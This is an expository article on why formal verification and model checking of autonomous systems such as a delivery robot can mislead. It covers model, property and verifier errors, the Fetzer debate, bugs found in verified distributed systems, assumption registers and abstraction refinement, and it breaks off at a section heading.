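# The limits of formal verification for autonomous systems: errors in models, properties and verifiers

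## What a model checker is given and what its answer means

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property. Model checking does this automatically. A program called a model checker works through every behaviour the model allows, looking for one that breaks the property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed the method independently in the early 1980s and shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. By then, according to their *Model Checking* (2009), hardware vendors and government agencies depended on it for large systems.

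Model checking is an obvious choice for robots, vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft that act on their own, since no test campaign can cover everything they will meet. It is also an awkward one, because the checker works only on engineers' descriptions of the machine, its surroundings and the requirement. Its answer applies to those descriptions, and whether it also applies to the machine depends on how good they are.

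### Autonomous systems and the loop they run in

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. The boundary is blurred, since a robot may plan its own path toward a goal that a remote operator sets. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) finds rough consensus on three marks of autonomy: independent decision-making, limited human intervention, and operation in complex and unpredictable environments. It classes a robot in an assembly plant as automated rather than autonomous, even if it works alone and intelligently, because its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict everything it will do. The environment is probably the most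 important of the three marks for verification, because the plant robot's surroundings have already been specified, while those of a robot in a public corridor have not.

An autonomous machine runs in a loop. Sensors measure the world, and perception software turns the measurements into a judgement such as "person ahead". Decision software picks an action. Control software and motors carry it out, which changes the world that the sensors measure next. Leahy and colleagues show how one simple rule, to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian, involves every part of the loop. The rule depends on what a pedestrian looks like in sensor signals, what to do about one, and how the machine executes the stop. Engineers describe these parts in different kinds of language, and checking any single part may be feasible while a claim about the whole remains hard to verify. One response is to check the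 parts separately. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) treats the machine as a decision-making program on top of a control system, leaves out the continuous physics, and applies model checking to the decisions.

For example, a delivery robot moves along a corridor at 2 m/s, reads its sensor every 0.5 s and can brake at 2 m/s². A person who is standing still comes into view when the gap is 3 m. The robot's decision rule is to brake until stopped if a reading shows a person.

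### States, runs, "always" and "eventually"

A *state* is a complete description of the model at one instant. For the robot, three numbers are enough: the gap to the person, the speed, and the time left until the next sensor reading. A *transition* is a step from one state to a possible next state. If the model's clock ticks every 0.1 s, a robot cruising with a gap of 300 cm and 0.5 s until the next reading moves to a state with a gap of 280 cm and 0.4 s left. A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows transitions, in principle forever. A robot that has stopped repeats its last state.

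A model often has more than one starting state, or more than one transition out of a state, and so more than one possible run. Modellers use this deliberately. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses it to represent whatever the designer does not know. For example, its model includes both the possibility that an obstacle slows down as the robot approaches and the possibility that it does not.

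To state requirements about runs, engineers write formulas in temporal logic, a notation for change over time that Amir Pnueli brought to the study of programs in 1977. Two operators carry most of the load:

- *Always*, written G. The formula G p holds on a run if p is true in every state of it.
- *Eventually*, written F. The formula F p holds on a run if p is true in at least one state of it, now or later.

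They also nest: G F p means that p comes true again and again without end. Clarke and colleagues call a requirement that nothing bad happens a *safety* property (G not-bad) and a requirement that something good happens a *liveness* property (F goal). The robot's safety property is

P = G not (gap = 0 and speed > 0),

or in words, the robot is never moving when the distance reaches zero. A liveness property for the same robot would be F delivered.

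A model satisfies one of these formulas only if every run from every starting state satisfies it. The model checker answers "yes" when this holds, so a "no" means only that at least one run fails.

### What the checker does

*Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) describes the classical set-up, in which the designer supplies a model of the system (M), a model of the environment (E) and a specification (P). The checker combines M with E so that they run together, and decides whether every run of the combination satisfies P.

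Because each run is infinite, the standard method is to search for a run that violates P instead of checking every run. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to do this for a finite model. The checker builds a small machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate P, combines it with the model, and searches the resulting graph for a path that both allow. If the search covers the whole graph and finds no such path, the answer is yes. Any path it finds is a *counterexample*, a behaviour of the model that violates P, and the checker prints it state by state.

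For the delivery robot, M fixes everything the robot does and E fixes where the person stands, but neither fixes when in the sensor cycle the person comes into view. If the person appears just as the sensor takes a reading, the robot brakes at once. If the person appears just after a reading, the robot continues at full speed for almost 0.5 s, until the next reading. With a tick of 0.1 s, there are six cases.

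| Wait for next reading (s) | Travelled before braking (m) | Travelled while braking (m) | Gap left when stopped (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On the worst run, the gap shrinks from 300 cm to 200 cm during the five-tick delay, then to 181, 164, 149 and so on as the robot brakes, until it stops with 100 cm left. The six runs contain 81 different states, and none of them has a gap of zero and a speed above zero, so the model checker's answer is yes.

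No violation can occur between two ticks in this example, because the gap only shrinks and is still at least 1 m at the end. In general, though, a model with a coarse clock can miss a violation that occurs between ticks.

The same figure comes out of a result that does not depend on ticks at all. Mitsch and colleagues prove that a robot can safely put off braking for one more control cycle if its distance to a stationary obstacle exceeds

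v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where v is the speed, b the braking power, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest delay before the next control decision. The opening term is the braking distance from the current speed. The rest covers what the robot travels during the delay, plus the extra braking it needs if it sped up in the meantime. The delivery robot holds its speed, so A is 0, and the formula gives 1 m + 1 m = 2 m. With A at 2 m/s² it gives 3.5 m, and a person who comes into view at 3 m would be too close. Mitsch and colleagues obtained the result with KeYmaera, a theorem prover: a program that helps its user construct a mathematical proof and does not visit states one by one. Their proof covers all values of the symbols at once, where the table covers a single robot. Theorem proving generally asks for more skill from the user, and a failed proof does not come with a counterexample.

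### Reading a counterexample

Suppose a corner hides the person until the robot is 1.5 m away. With a wait of 0.2 s or less, the robot still stops in time, since it needs at most 1.4 m. With a wait of 0.3 s, it cruises for 0.6 m, has 0.9 m left for a braking distance of 1 m, and hits the person at about 0.6 m/s. The checker returns "no" and prints a run like this one. A tester who ran only a few trials, all with short waits, would have seen no collision.

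The altered example also shows that a property and its opposite can both fail. "The robot never hits the person" fails because three of the six runs end in contact, and "The robot eventually hits the person" fails because the other three do not.

Real counterexamples are usually harder to foresee. In *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on model checking, Katoen (2007) gives a short program in which three processes share a number x that starts at 0. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 whenever it equals 200. The model checker SPIN stored 12,609 states and found a run in which x leaves the range 0 to 200, even though the conditions appear to make that impossible. In this run, x has just reached 200 when the subtracting process tests it and finds that it is above 0. Before that process subtracts, the resetting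 process sets x to 0, so the subtraction makes x −1. Katoen fixes this by making each test and the change that follows it a single indivisible step.

Errors of this sort arise from the timing between components that are each correct alone, and they can easily occur in a robot whose sensing, decisions and motors all run on separate clocks. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) gives finding such corner cases as the main reason to choose exhaustive checking over its alternatives. Katoen's main example is the Needham–Schroeder protocol, an encryption scheme in which model checking exposed a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years.

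A liveness property needs a different kind of counterexample, because no finite part of a run can show that something never happens. The checker looks for a path into a loop in which the required condition stays false. When it checks whether the delivery robot eventually delivers its parcel, it finds a run in which the robot stops 1 m from the person and repeats that state forever. This run follows correctly from the model, but it is an artefact of a modelled environment in which the person never moves.

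### State explosion and abstraction

The gap in the robot model can take 301 values (0 to 300 cm), the speed 11 and the wait 6, which makes 19,866 combinations, though only 81 of them occur on any run. If the person walks, with a position and a speed on equally fine scales, the number of combinations rises to about 66 million, and a second walker raises it to about 218 billion. Many of these will never occur either, but the checker has to compute which ones do.

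The number of states in a model can grow exponentially with the number of components, a problem called *state explosion*. Clarke and colleagues note that n components with m states each can have mⁿ states together, and that an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ. The running time of the basic algorithms is proportional to the number of states, so it can also grow exponentially as components are added. Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm can avoid the problem in the worst case. A check may therefore run out of memory before it produces a yes or no, in which case we learn nothing about whether the property holds.

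Much of the field's research since the 1980s has tried to raise the limit. Emerson estimated in the 2009 lecture that storing states one at a time was adequate for about a million of them, and computers have become more powerful since. *Symbolic* model checking, which represents large sets of states by compact formulas, reached 10²⁰ states and later more than 10¹²⁰. Katoen mentions a model of a train system with 10⁴⁷⁶ states. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the compression depends on regular structure. Digital circuits have more of it than software does, so the state count reached for one kind of system is a poor guide to what can be checked in another.

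*Bounded* model checking instead examines only runs up to some length k. It finds bugs quickly. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 memory elements in which it found an error 37 steps deep in 69 seconds. But finding no error within k steps proves that the property holds only if k is shown to be long enough. The delivery robot can take 15 ticks to stop, so a search to depth 15 is enough, while a search to depth 10 leaves the end of some runs unexamined. Interpreting a bounded result therefore requires knowing k and why it was chosen.

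The remaining approach is to make the model smaller, which is usually necessary for a machine in the physical world. *Abstraction* means leaving detail out of a model so that a checker can analyse it. The robot example already treats the robot as a point, the floor as flat and dry, and time as a series of ticks, with only one person in the corridor. Mitsch and colleagues also model their robot as a point, and they compensate by adding its size to the obstacles. They leave out the part of the navigation software that picks the best route. With this simpler model, they prove the stronger claim that every route the software could pick from is safe.

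The property being checked determines which details a model can leave out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind model checking and theorem proving as "property-specific abstractions". The state of the robot's battery doesn't affect whether it stops in time, so long as the brakes work without it, but it can affect whether the parcel ever arrives, so a model that works well for the first property may be useless for the second. A yes for the simplified model also holds for the original if the simplified model keeps every behaviour of the original and perhaps adds some (an over-approximation), but may not hold if it loses some (an under-approximation).

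### Verification and validation

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, quotes the engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between verification ("Am I building the product right?") and validation ("Am I building the right product?"). In model checking, verification means determining whether the model meets the property, which the tool does. Validation means determining whether M, E and P are the right ones, and the tool is not much help with that.

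Validation compares a formal model or property with something that is not formal. To validate the figure of 2 m/s² for the brakes, somebody has to drive the robot at 2 m/s and measure where it stops. Validating the assumption that the person is motionless requires watching people in corridors, and validating P requires asking whoever wanted a safe robot whether this formula is what they meant. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". Fisher and colleagues call model checking "garbage-in, garbage-out", and say the biggest bottlenecks in using it are writing the model and writing the property, because both are hard to finish and validate.

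*Program model checking* narrows the gap between model and system by examining the actual code instead of a hand-written model of it. This removes one source of error but makes the check slower and more complex. The brakes, the floor and the person must still be modelled, and experience with hardware suggests that the surprises come from these parts. Farrell and colleagues report on a system for grasping space debris whose engineers had formalised 20 requirements, carried out static proofs, and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The physical tests exposed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

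### How a yes can mislead, and a no

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model, from an operational one, which holds for a real system in its surroundings. The model checker's yes for the delivery robot is an abstract guarantee, and there are several ways the robot could still run into someone even though that answer is correct or appears to be.

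The system model may be wrong. Worn tyres can make the braking distance longer than the one metre in the model, and a sensor that misses a person in a dark coat in one reading doubles the wait for detection. None of the model's six runs includes either event, so the checker could not find a failure caused by either one.

The environment model may be wrong. In the simplest case, the person walks toward the robot. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the *reality gap*, and says the operating environment is arguably the biggest challenge outside the system itself. Bruyère and colleagues say it may be impossible to provide a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment when software deals with people, as when a self-driving car meets human drivers.

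The property may be wrong. P forbids motion at zero distance, so a robot that stops one centimetre from a person satisfies it. A robot also satisfies P if, because of a mistake in the model, no person ever comes into view. This result is called a vacuous pass.

The model checker may also be wrong, because it is a large program with bugs of its own. If it is unsound, it can answer yes when the property fails in the model, even if the model is accurate and the property is stated correctly.

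A "no" answer deserves as much suspicion as a "yes" but gets less, perhaps because a counterexample looks concrete. Suppose an engineer saves memory by having the model record only which metre of the gap the robot is in, and lets a moving robot pass into the next metre at any tick. The checker then finds a run in which the robot uses up all 3 m in 0.3 s and hits the person. The real robot would have to travel at 10 m/s to do that. Clarke and colleagues call such a run a *spurious* counterexample, and they describe replaying it on the more detailed model before treating it as a bug. If the run cannot happen there, the checker uses it to determine which detail to put back, then runs the check again.

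## Listing the assumptions behind a result

When a model checker reports that the delivery robot satisfies a property, the result depends on assumptions about tyres, sensors and people in corridors. The model checker does not list these assumptions, so someone has to write them down before anyone can test them.

### From the model to the machine

Li and colleagues give a rule for when a result about a model carries over to a real system:

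(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letter m stands for the model, which for the delivery robot includes the system model M and the environment model E, and x stands for anything else that engineers prepared in advance and relied on, such as calibration logs or training data. Ĝ is the abstract guarantee. The letter w stands for the real machine, e for the conditions it meets, and G for the operational guarantee. A is the set of assumptions, and u is the tuple (w, e, m, x), because an assumption may compare any of these four with any other.

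This means that if the model has the property, and the assumptions linking the model to the world are true, then the real system has the property in its real surroundings. For the delivery robot, Ĝ is the formula P, and G is the claim that this robot will not run into a person in this building. One assumption in A is that the brakes slow this robot by at least 2 m/s², which compares a number in m with a fact about w.

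Whether A is true has to be determined by measurement, so Li and colleagues require every assumption to be falsifiable. They left out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because no measurement could show them to be false. The same rule excludes "the brakes are adequate" but allows "the brakes slow the fully loaded robot by at least 2 m/s² on a wet floor".

The robot may still avoid a collision when one of the proof's assumptions is false. If the brakes slow it at only 1.5 m/s², for example, it still stops about 0.67 m from a person who is standing still. But the proof no longer gives a reason to expect safety, and someone has to repeat the check with the worse figure.

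Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (safeguards that act while a system operates) to find out which assumptions researchers state in practice. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, which they grouped into four categories. The shares are therefore calculated out of 637 tags, not the 423 assumptions.

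| Category | What it covers | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the system, how well it fits, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults and tampering, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Motion, actuators, starting conditions, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

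Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Few safety claims stated what the perception software has to get right, although missing an obstacle is an obvious way to hit it. Perception also made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety claims than of those behind claims about feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues point to work by Yang and Ozay that does better. Its safety proof explicitly assumes that no more than a set number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length.

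Many of the safety guarantees also held only from particular starting conditions. The guarantee for the delivery robot, for example, covers only runs that start with a gap of 3 m.

The 8.5% may be somewhat too low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some sensing assumptions could have been counted under their broadest tag, system abstraction, and that their choice of papers probably under-represents work on perception. Some papers may also have omitted assumptions because of page limits, and companies may keep better lists than academics publish. Even so, anyone judging a published safety proof will probably have to reconstruct its perception assumptions.

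### The argument that no proof reaches the machine

An older criticism is that listing assumptions cannot make formal verification of a robot possible, because proofs are about mathematical objects and a robot isn't one.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. Smith argues that proving the software correct would probably not have helped. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and people write both using the same model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, the specification does too, and the proof can still succeed. Smith proposed calling the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness.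 He observed that logicians had a theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because programmers build simulators from models too.

Smith also doubted that anyone could finish the list of assumptions. In his example, a contract for a refrigerator specifies an inside temperature between 3 and 6 °C, but the buyer forgets to say that the refrigerator shouldn't throw out projectiles when the door opens. The contract also fails to address a customer who puts a working toaster inside and complains about the temperature. Smith still called formal proofs very useful, mainly because trying to construct one forces people to spell out their model, and they find bugs in the process.

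In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (*Communications of the ACM*, 1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a computer. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things such as algorithms, from relative verification, which applies to physical things but is never conclusive, because we know how they behave only from experience. A running program is a physical process, so it can be verified only in the relative sense. The logician Jon Barwise sets out the argument and the replies to it in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989).

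Fetzer's main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program could in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise also quoted the passage, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to say that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer's objection holds if Hoare meant the surroundings. If he meant the description, the deduction is possible, and it is useful to the extent that the description fits the surroundings.

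Verification researchers were furious. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter with ten signatories, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a "straw man", since he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare held that position. The charge was not entirely fair, because some in the field did have very high hopes. McCarthy (1989), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in a draft reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, that the goal of verification is to eliminate the need to test a program on cases. But the draft also lists what can still go wrong with a verified program: the machine, its manual, the compiler, the program that checks the proof, and the specification.

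McCarthy's draft also gives the most practical answer to Fetzer. He imagines a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport and gives it two specifications. The first relates the program's inputs to its outputs, such as requiring it to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radio links, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and the absence of any aircraft outside the system. Given a mathematical theory of these conditions, one can also prove that the program meets the second specification, and the proof is as reliable as the theory.

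Barwise reaches much the same view. Engineers routinely apply theorems to bridges and orbits, and are justified when they have good evidence that the model fits. He considers computers unusually easy to model, since people designed them to behave in a regular way. But he writes that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users and surroundings. This is a problem for verifying autonomous systems, because their behaviour depends on their surroundings.

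Fetzer's argument does not show that verification is impossible. Ladkin (2019) gives a counterexample in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. If a specification is true whatever happens, a one-step proof shows that a real program on real hardware meets it. The counterexample is sound, but the resulting guarantee rules nothing out. Proving that a system meets a specification that does rule out a physical event, such as a collision, requires assumptions about the physical world. Fetzer refuted the version of the transfer rule that omits the assumptions, A.

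He more or less agreed. In a newsgroup post of February 1990, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, he rejected the thesis that proofs give a conclusive guarantee of performance, but accepted that they give inconclusive evidence and belong among the methods for assessing software. Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, objected in the same thread that nothing provides a conclusive guarantee, certainly not testing. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later made nearly the same point Smith had made in 1985. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

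Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that the argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. He asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what was left to test in seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions all have formal proofs. Klein's answer included code that is assumed correct in the proof, configurations the proof doesn't cover, timing, and whether the kernel's interface does what its designers intended.

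The problem in Smith's refrigerator example is harder to solve. Engineers can test an assumption once they have listed it, but no proof can show that the list is complete. Knowing which assumptions tend to turn out false would therefore help.

### Where the assumptions failed in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence on this. The researchers examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several servers and keeps them consistent using a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. The developers of each system had proved that their code implements its protocol correctly. The researchers read the code, tested it with deliberately unreliable networks and disks, and checked whether bugs known from one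 system occurred in the others.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the interface code, which connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs assumed how this code behaves but did not verify it. Three other bugs were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications. The study found none in the verified protocols.

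| Where | Bugs | A false assumption | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code: messages | 5 | Each packet arrives exactly once | A repeated packet overwrites new data with old |
| Interface code: disk | 3 | A crash cannot interrupt an update halfway | A crash during a save destroys stored data |
| Interface code: resource limits | 3 | A message can be any size | A server crashes when it has to catch up on a long backlog |
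| Verification tools | 3 | No reported error means that the proof succeeded | An incorrect program passes |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification covers everything users rely on | A server that carries out one request twice passes |
| Verified protocols | 0 | | |

Nine of the 11 interface bugs could make a server crash or hang. One of these crashes occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified source. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, another server built a list of the missing entries. The function that built the list called itself once per entry, so the server running it ran out of stack memory. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

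The bugs in the verification tools are the most alarming because they could have undermined any proof the tools checked. IronFleet's developers wrote their code for a verifier called Dafny, which passes logical questions to a prover called Z3. A separate build tool ran Dafny on each file, read its output, and compiled the program if it found no errors. When Z3 crashed, Dafny still printed its usual summary, which counted only the errors Z3 had found, followed by a message reporting the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, so if Z3 crashed before finding any errors, the tool would compile any program, even one containing the assertion "false".

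Fonseca and colleagues discovered this because of another bug. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. But a memory shortage on one machine could also have stopped Z3, and that failure would have been occasional and silent. A fault in Boogie, a component between Dafny and Z3, had a similar effect. If the user interrupted a run on Linux or macOS, Dafny reported that the files had passed, although the tool did not then build the program. All these errors were in the code that runs the logical reasoning and reports its results, and the researchers found none in the parts of the tools that do the reasoning.

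The specification bugs also left the existing servers working correctly, but would have let a faulty version pass verification. IronFleet's servers contained code to discard repeated requests. The researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification, because the specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug. They knew about the omission, and as they understood the consistency property they had promised, it did not include that requirement. A user who understood the property differently would have been relying on something nobody had proved. In Chapar, a check in a sample client program could never fail, because it tested a condition that was always true at that point.

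The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence for verification. The researchers looked specifically for them for more than eight months. In a one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555, with at least one in every system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have more features and many more users. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three, had no interface bugs.

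The evidence that failures cluster at the interface is weaker. Sixteen bugs in three prototypes is a small sample, and the researchers did not search the operating systems or the hardware, which may have contained more. Even so, the interface components were typically a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Most of the false assumptions were easy to test once someone had thought of them. The researchers built a toolkit that repeats and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short, and gives the verifier programs that should fail verification. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

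None of these were autonomous systems; they store data and have no sensors or motors. We therefore can't use the proportions in the table to predict what to expect in a robot. The lesson about where to look still applies, because the arrangement is the same: unverified code passes information to a verified core and passes the core's commands back out. In the delivery robot, this code includes the sensor driver, the perception software and the link to the motors. A fault much like Chapar's repeated packet could occur there. If the link delivers an old "corridor clear" reading in place of a fresh one, the robot drives on for another half second, as it would if the sensor had failed to detect the person. The robot's interface is also harder to test than a server's, because people can look unlike those in the training data in far more ways than a network can mishandle a packet. Li and colleagues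 also found that researchers stated less about perception than about anything else.

### A register for the delivery robot

An assumption register lists everything that must be true for the result to apply, with a test for each item. The 14 tags that Li and colleagues used are good prompts for a first draft. On a second pass, the writer can trace information from the sensor to the motors and note each point where it passes through code or hardware that the proof does not cover.

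The limits in the register below come from the earlier formula for stopping distance, which at constant speed reduces to vε + v²/2b. The stopping distance must not exceed the distance at which the person comes into view. The row on a moving person adds the distance the person covers before the robot stops. Each limit assumes that only one figure differs from the model.

| Assumption | Where it enters | What fails if it is false | How to test it |
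|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s² | System model, braking steps | Below 1 m/s², the robot can hit the person | Measure stops from 2 m/s with a full load, worn tyres and a wet floor |
| The robot never exceeds 2 m/s | System model, starting state | Above about 2.6 m/s, it can hit the person | Time it over a marked distance, including down ramps |
| A fresh reading arrives at least every 0.5 s | System model, sensor clock | With gaps of more than 1 s, it can hit the person | Log arrival times while the robot's computer is under full load |
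| Every reading of a visible person reports a person | Link between environment model and decision rule | One miss can use up the whole 1 m margin; two in a row can mean contact at full speed | Count misses, and runs of misses, with dark coats, wheelchairs, children and poor light |
| People come into view at least 3 m away | Environment model, starting state | Below 2 m, some runs end in contact | Measure sight lines at every door and corner on the route |
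| People stand still | Environment model | The robot can hit anyone who approaches faster than about 0.67 m/s | Record how people move in the corridor |
| Readings and commands arrive whole, once and in order | Unstated: the model has no messages | The robot acts on an old reading or never receives the command to brake | Repeat, delay and truncate messages on a test bench |
| The control program keeps running | Unstated: the model has no crashes | The robot may continue at its last speed | Run the program for days, then kill it at full speed on a test track |
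| P expresses what people mean by "safe" | Property | A stop 1 cm from someone's legs passes | Show borderline runs to the people who use the corridor |
| The yes comes from a search that finished | Model checker and the scripts around it | There may be no proof to transfer | Run the same tools on the version with the corner at 1.5 m and require a "no" |

Unlike the other rows, the last one concerns whether anyone has established Ĝ at all, and it is there because of IronFleet's build tool. A reader of the model would probably miss the assumptions in the two "unstated" rows, because nothing in the model corresponds to them.

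The robot can also monitor some of these conditions, such as the interval between readings, while it runs. Only testing can support the others, and statistical methods are needed to determine how much confidence a given number of tests justifies.

The limits hold only one at a time, because most of the rows use up the same spare metre. Braking at 1.5 m/s² is within its limit, and so is a single missed reading, but together they raise the stopping distance to 3.33 m, and the robot hits the person at about 1 m/s. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a short sensitivity analysis with each guarantee to show how the result changes under tighter or looser sensing assumptions. For this robot, the analysis should vary the braking, the delay and the viewing distance together, because a wet floor and a missed reading can easily occur together.

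## Checking the model of the system

Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the corridor, and the delivery robot now brakes at 0.8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². From 2 m/s, it needs up to 3.5 m to stop: 2.5 m to brake, plus up to 1 m while it waits for the next sensor reading. The person comes into view at 3 m, so in the worst case the robot hits them at about 0.9 m/s. The proof for the dry floor is still valid because it is about a robot that brakes at 2 m/s², so nothing that happens in the corridor can refute it.

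The mistake was to give the brakes a single strength. A better model lets the deceleration take any value from 0.8 to 2 m/s² at every tick. This covers every stop the real brakes can make on a wet, dry or patchy floor, along with some they never make, such as stops where the grip jumps up and down ten times a second. The model checker now reports the wet-floor collision as a counterexample, so the engineers have to change the robot. Limiting its speed to 1.8 m/s would be enough, since it would then stop within 2.93 m.

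### Which answers carry over to the machine

The model with the range of braking strengths is therefore an *over-approximation*. An *under-approximation* leaves out some behaviours of the real system and, in the strict sense, adds none. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives bounded model checking as an example.

A property of the form "this never happens" fails only if some run breaks it. If the model includes every run of the real system, an engineer can rely on a proof that the model has no bad run, because the system then has none either. If the model includes only runs that the system can produce, any bad run found in the model is also a bad run of the system.

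| The model | If the checker answers yes | If the checker answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The system has the property | The run may be spurious; replay it in more detail |
| Under-approximation | Only the modelled runs are known to be safe | The violation is real |
| Leaves out some behaviours and adds others | Little follows for the system | The run may be spurious |

The top row also covers many liveness properties. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues proved that a yes for the simplified model carries over to the original for a broad class of formulas about all runs. They illustrate the spurious no with a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. If a modeller merges green and yellow into one state called "go", the real light's step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go".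 The merged model can then stay at "go" forever, so the checker reports that red may never return, although the real light always returns to red.

Most handwritten models probably belong in the bottom row. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes a model of a BMW control system for automated driving, which has to pick the right fallback mode after any one or two failures. At each step of the model, which represents 10 ms, every control unit recalculates its state and the results spread instantly. Messages in a car take time, so the modellers have to add any important delays by hand. Fritzsch and colleagues warn that abstraction can both hide failures and introduce ones the vehicle doesn't have.

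### Refining a model that is too coarse

An over-approximation can be so loose that every run the checker finds is spurious. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the repair of such models in a loop. The earlier coarse robot model, which tracks the gap only in whole metres, illustrates how this loop works.

1. *Check the coarse model.* The checker finds a run that goes from the third metre to the second, the first and then contact, in three ticks.
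2. *Replay the run on the detailed model.* The robot starts at 300 cm and covers 20 cm in a tick. After one tick it is at 280 cm, still in the third metre, though the coarse run needs it in the second. The run is spurious.
3. *Split the state where the replay got stuck.* At full speed, a robot can leave the third metre within a tick only from 220 cm or less. The checker divides that metre into 201–220 cm and 221–300 cm, and the spurious run disappears.
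4. *Check again.* The next counterexample takes four ticks and fails in the same way.

Twelve such splits divide the 3 m into slices of 20 cm, and the resulting model satisfies P. The gap now has 16 possible values, counting contact, compared with 301 in the detailed model. The sliced model satisfies P only narrowly, since it still contains a run in which the robot comes to rest touching the person, which P permits because the speed is zero. Refinement restores only as much detail as the property needs, so the refined model is not a sound basis for estimating the robot's safety margin.

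Choosing where to split is the hard part. Finding the refinement that keeps the model smallest is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, so Clarke and colleagues use a quick method that works well enough. Another way to find a split is to compute a formula called a Craig interpolant, which *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains. Call the first part of the spurious run A and the rest B. The run is impossible, so A and B contradict each other. An interpolant follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only variables that appear in both. Here A is "the gap is 300 cm" and B is "after the robot moves 20 cm, the gap is 200 cm or less". One interpolant is "the gap is more than 220 cm", which gives the same split as step 3.

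Clarke and colleagues tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines that two other model checkers had failed to verify. Their program abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error in the design.

But the refinement loop only compares a coarse model with a more detailed one. If the detailed model represents the floor as dry and the real floor is wet, refinement will not correct the error.

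### The Remote Agent

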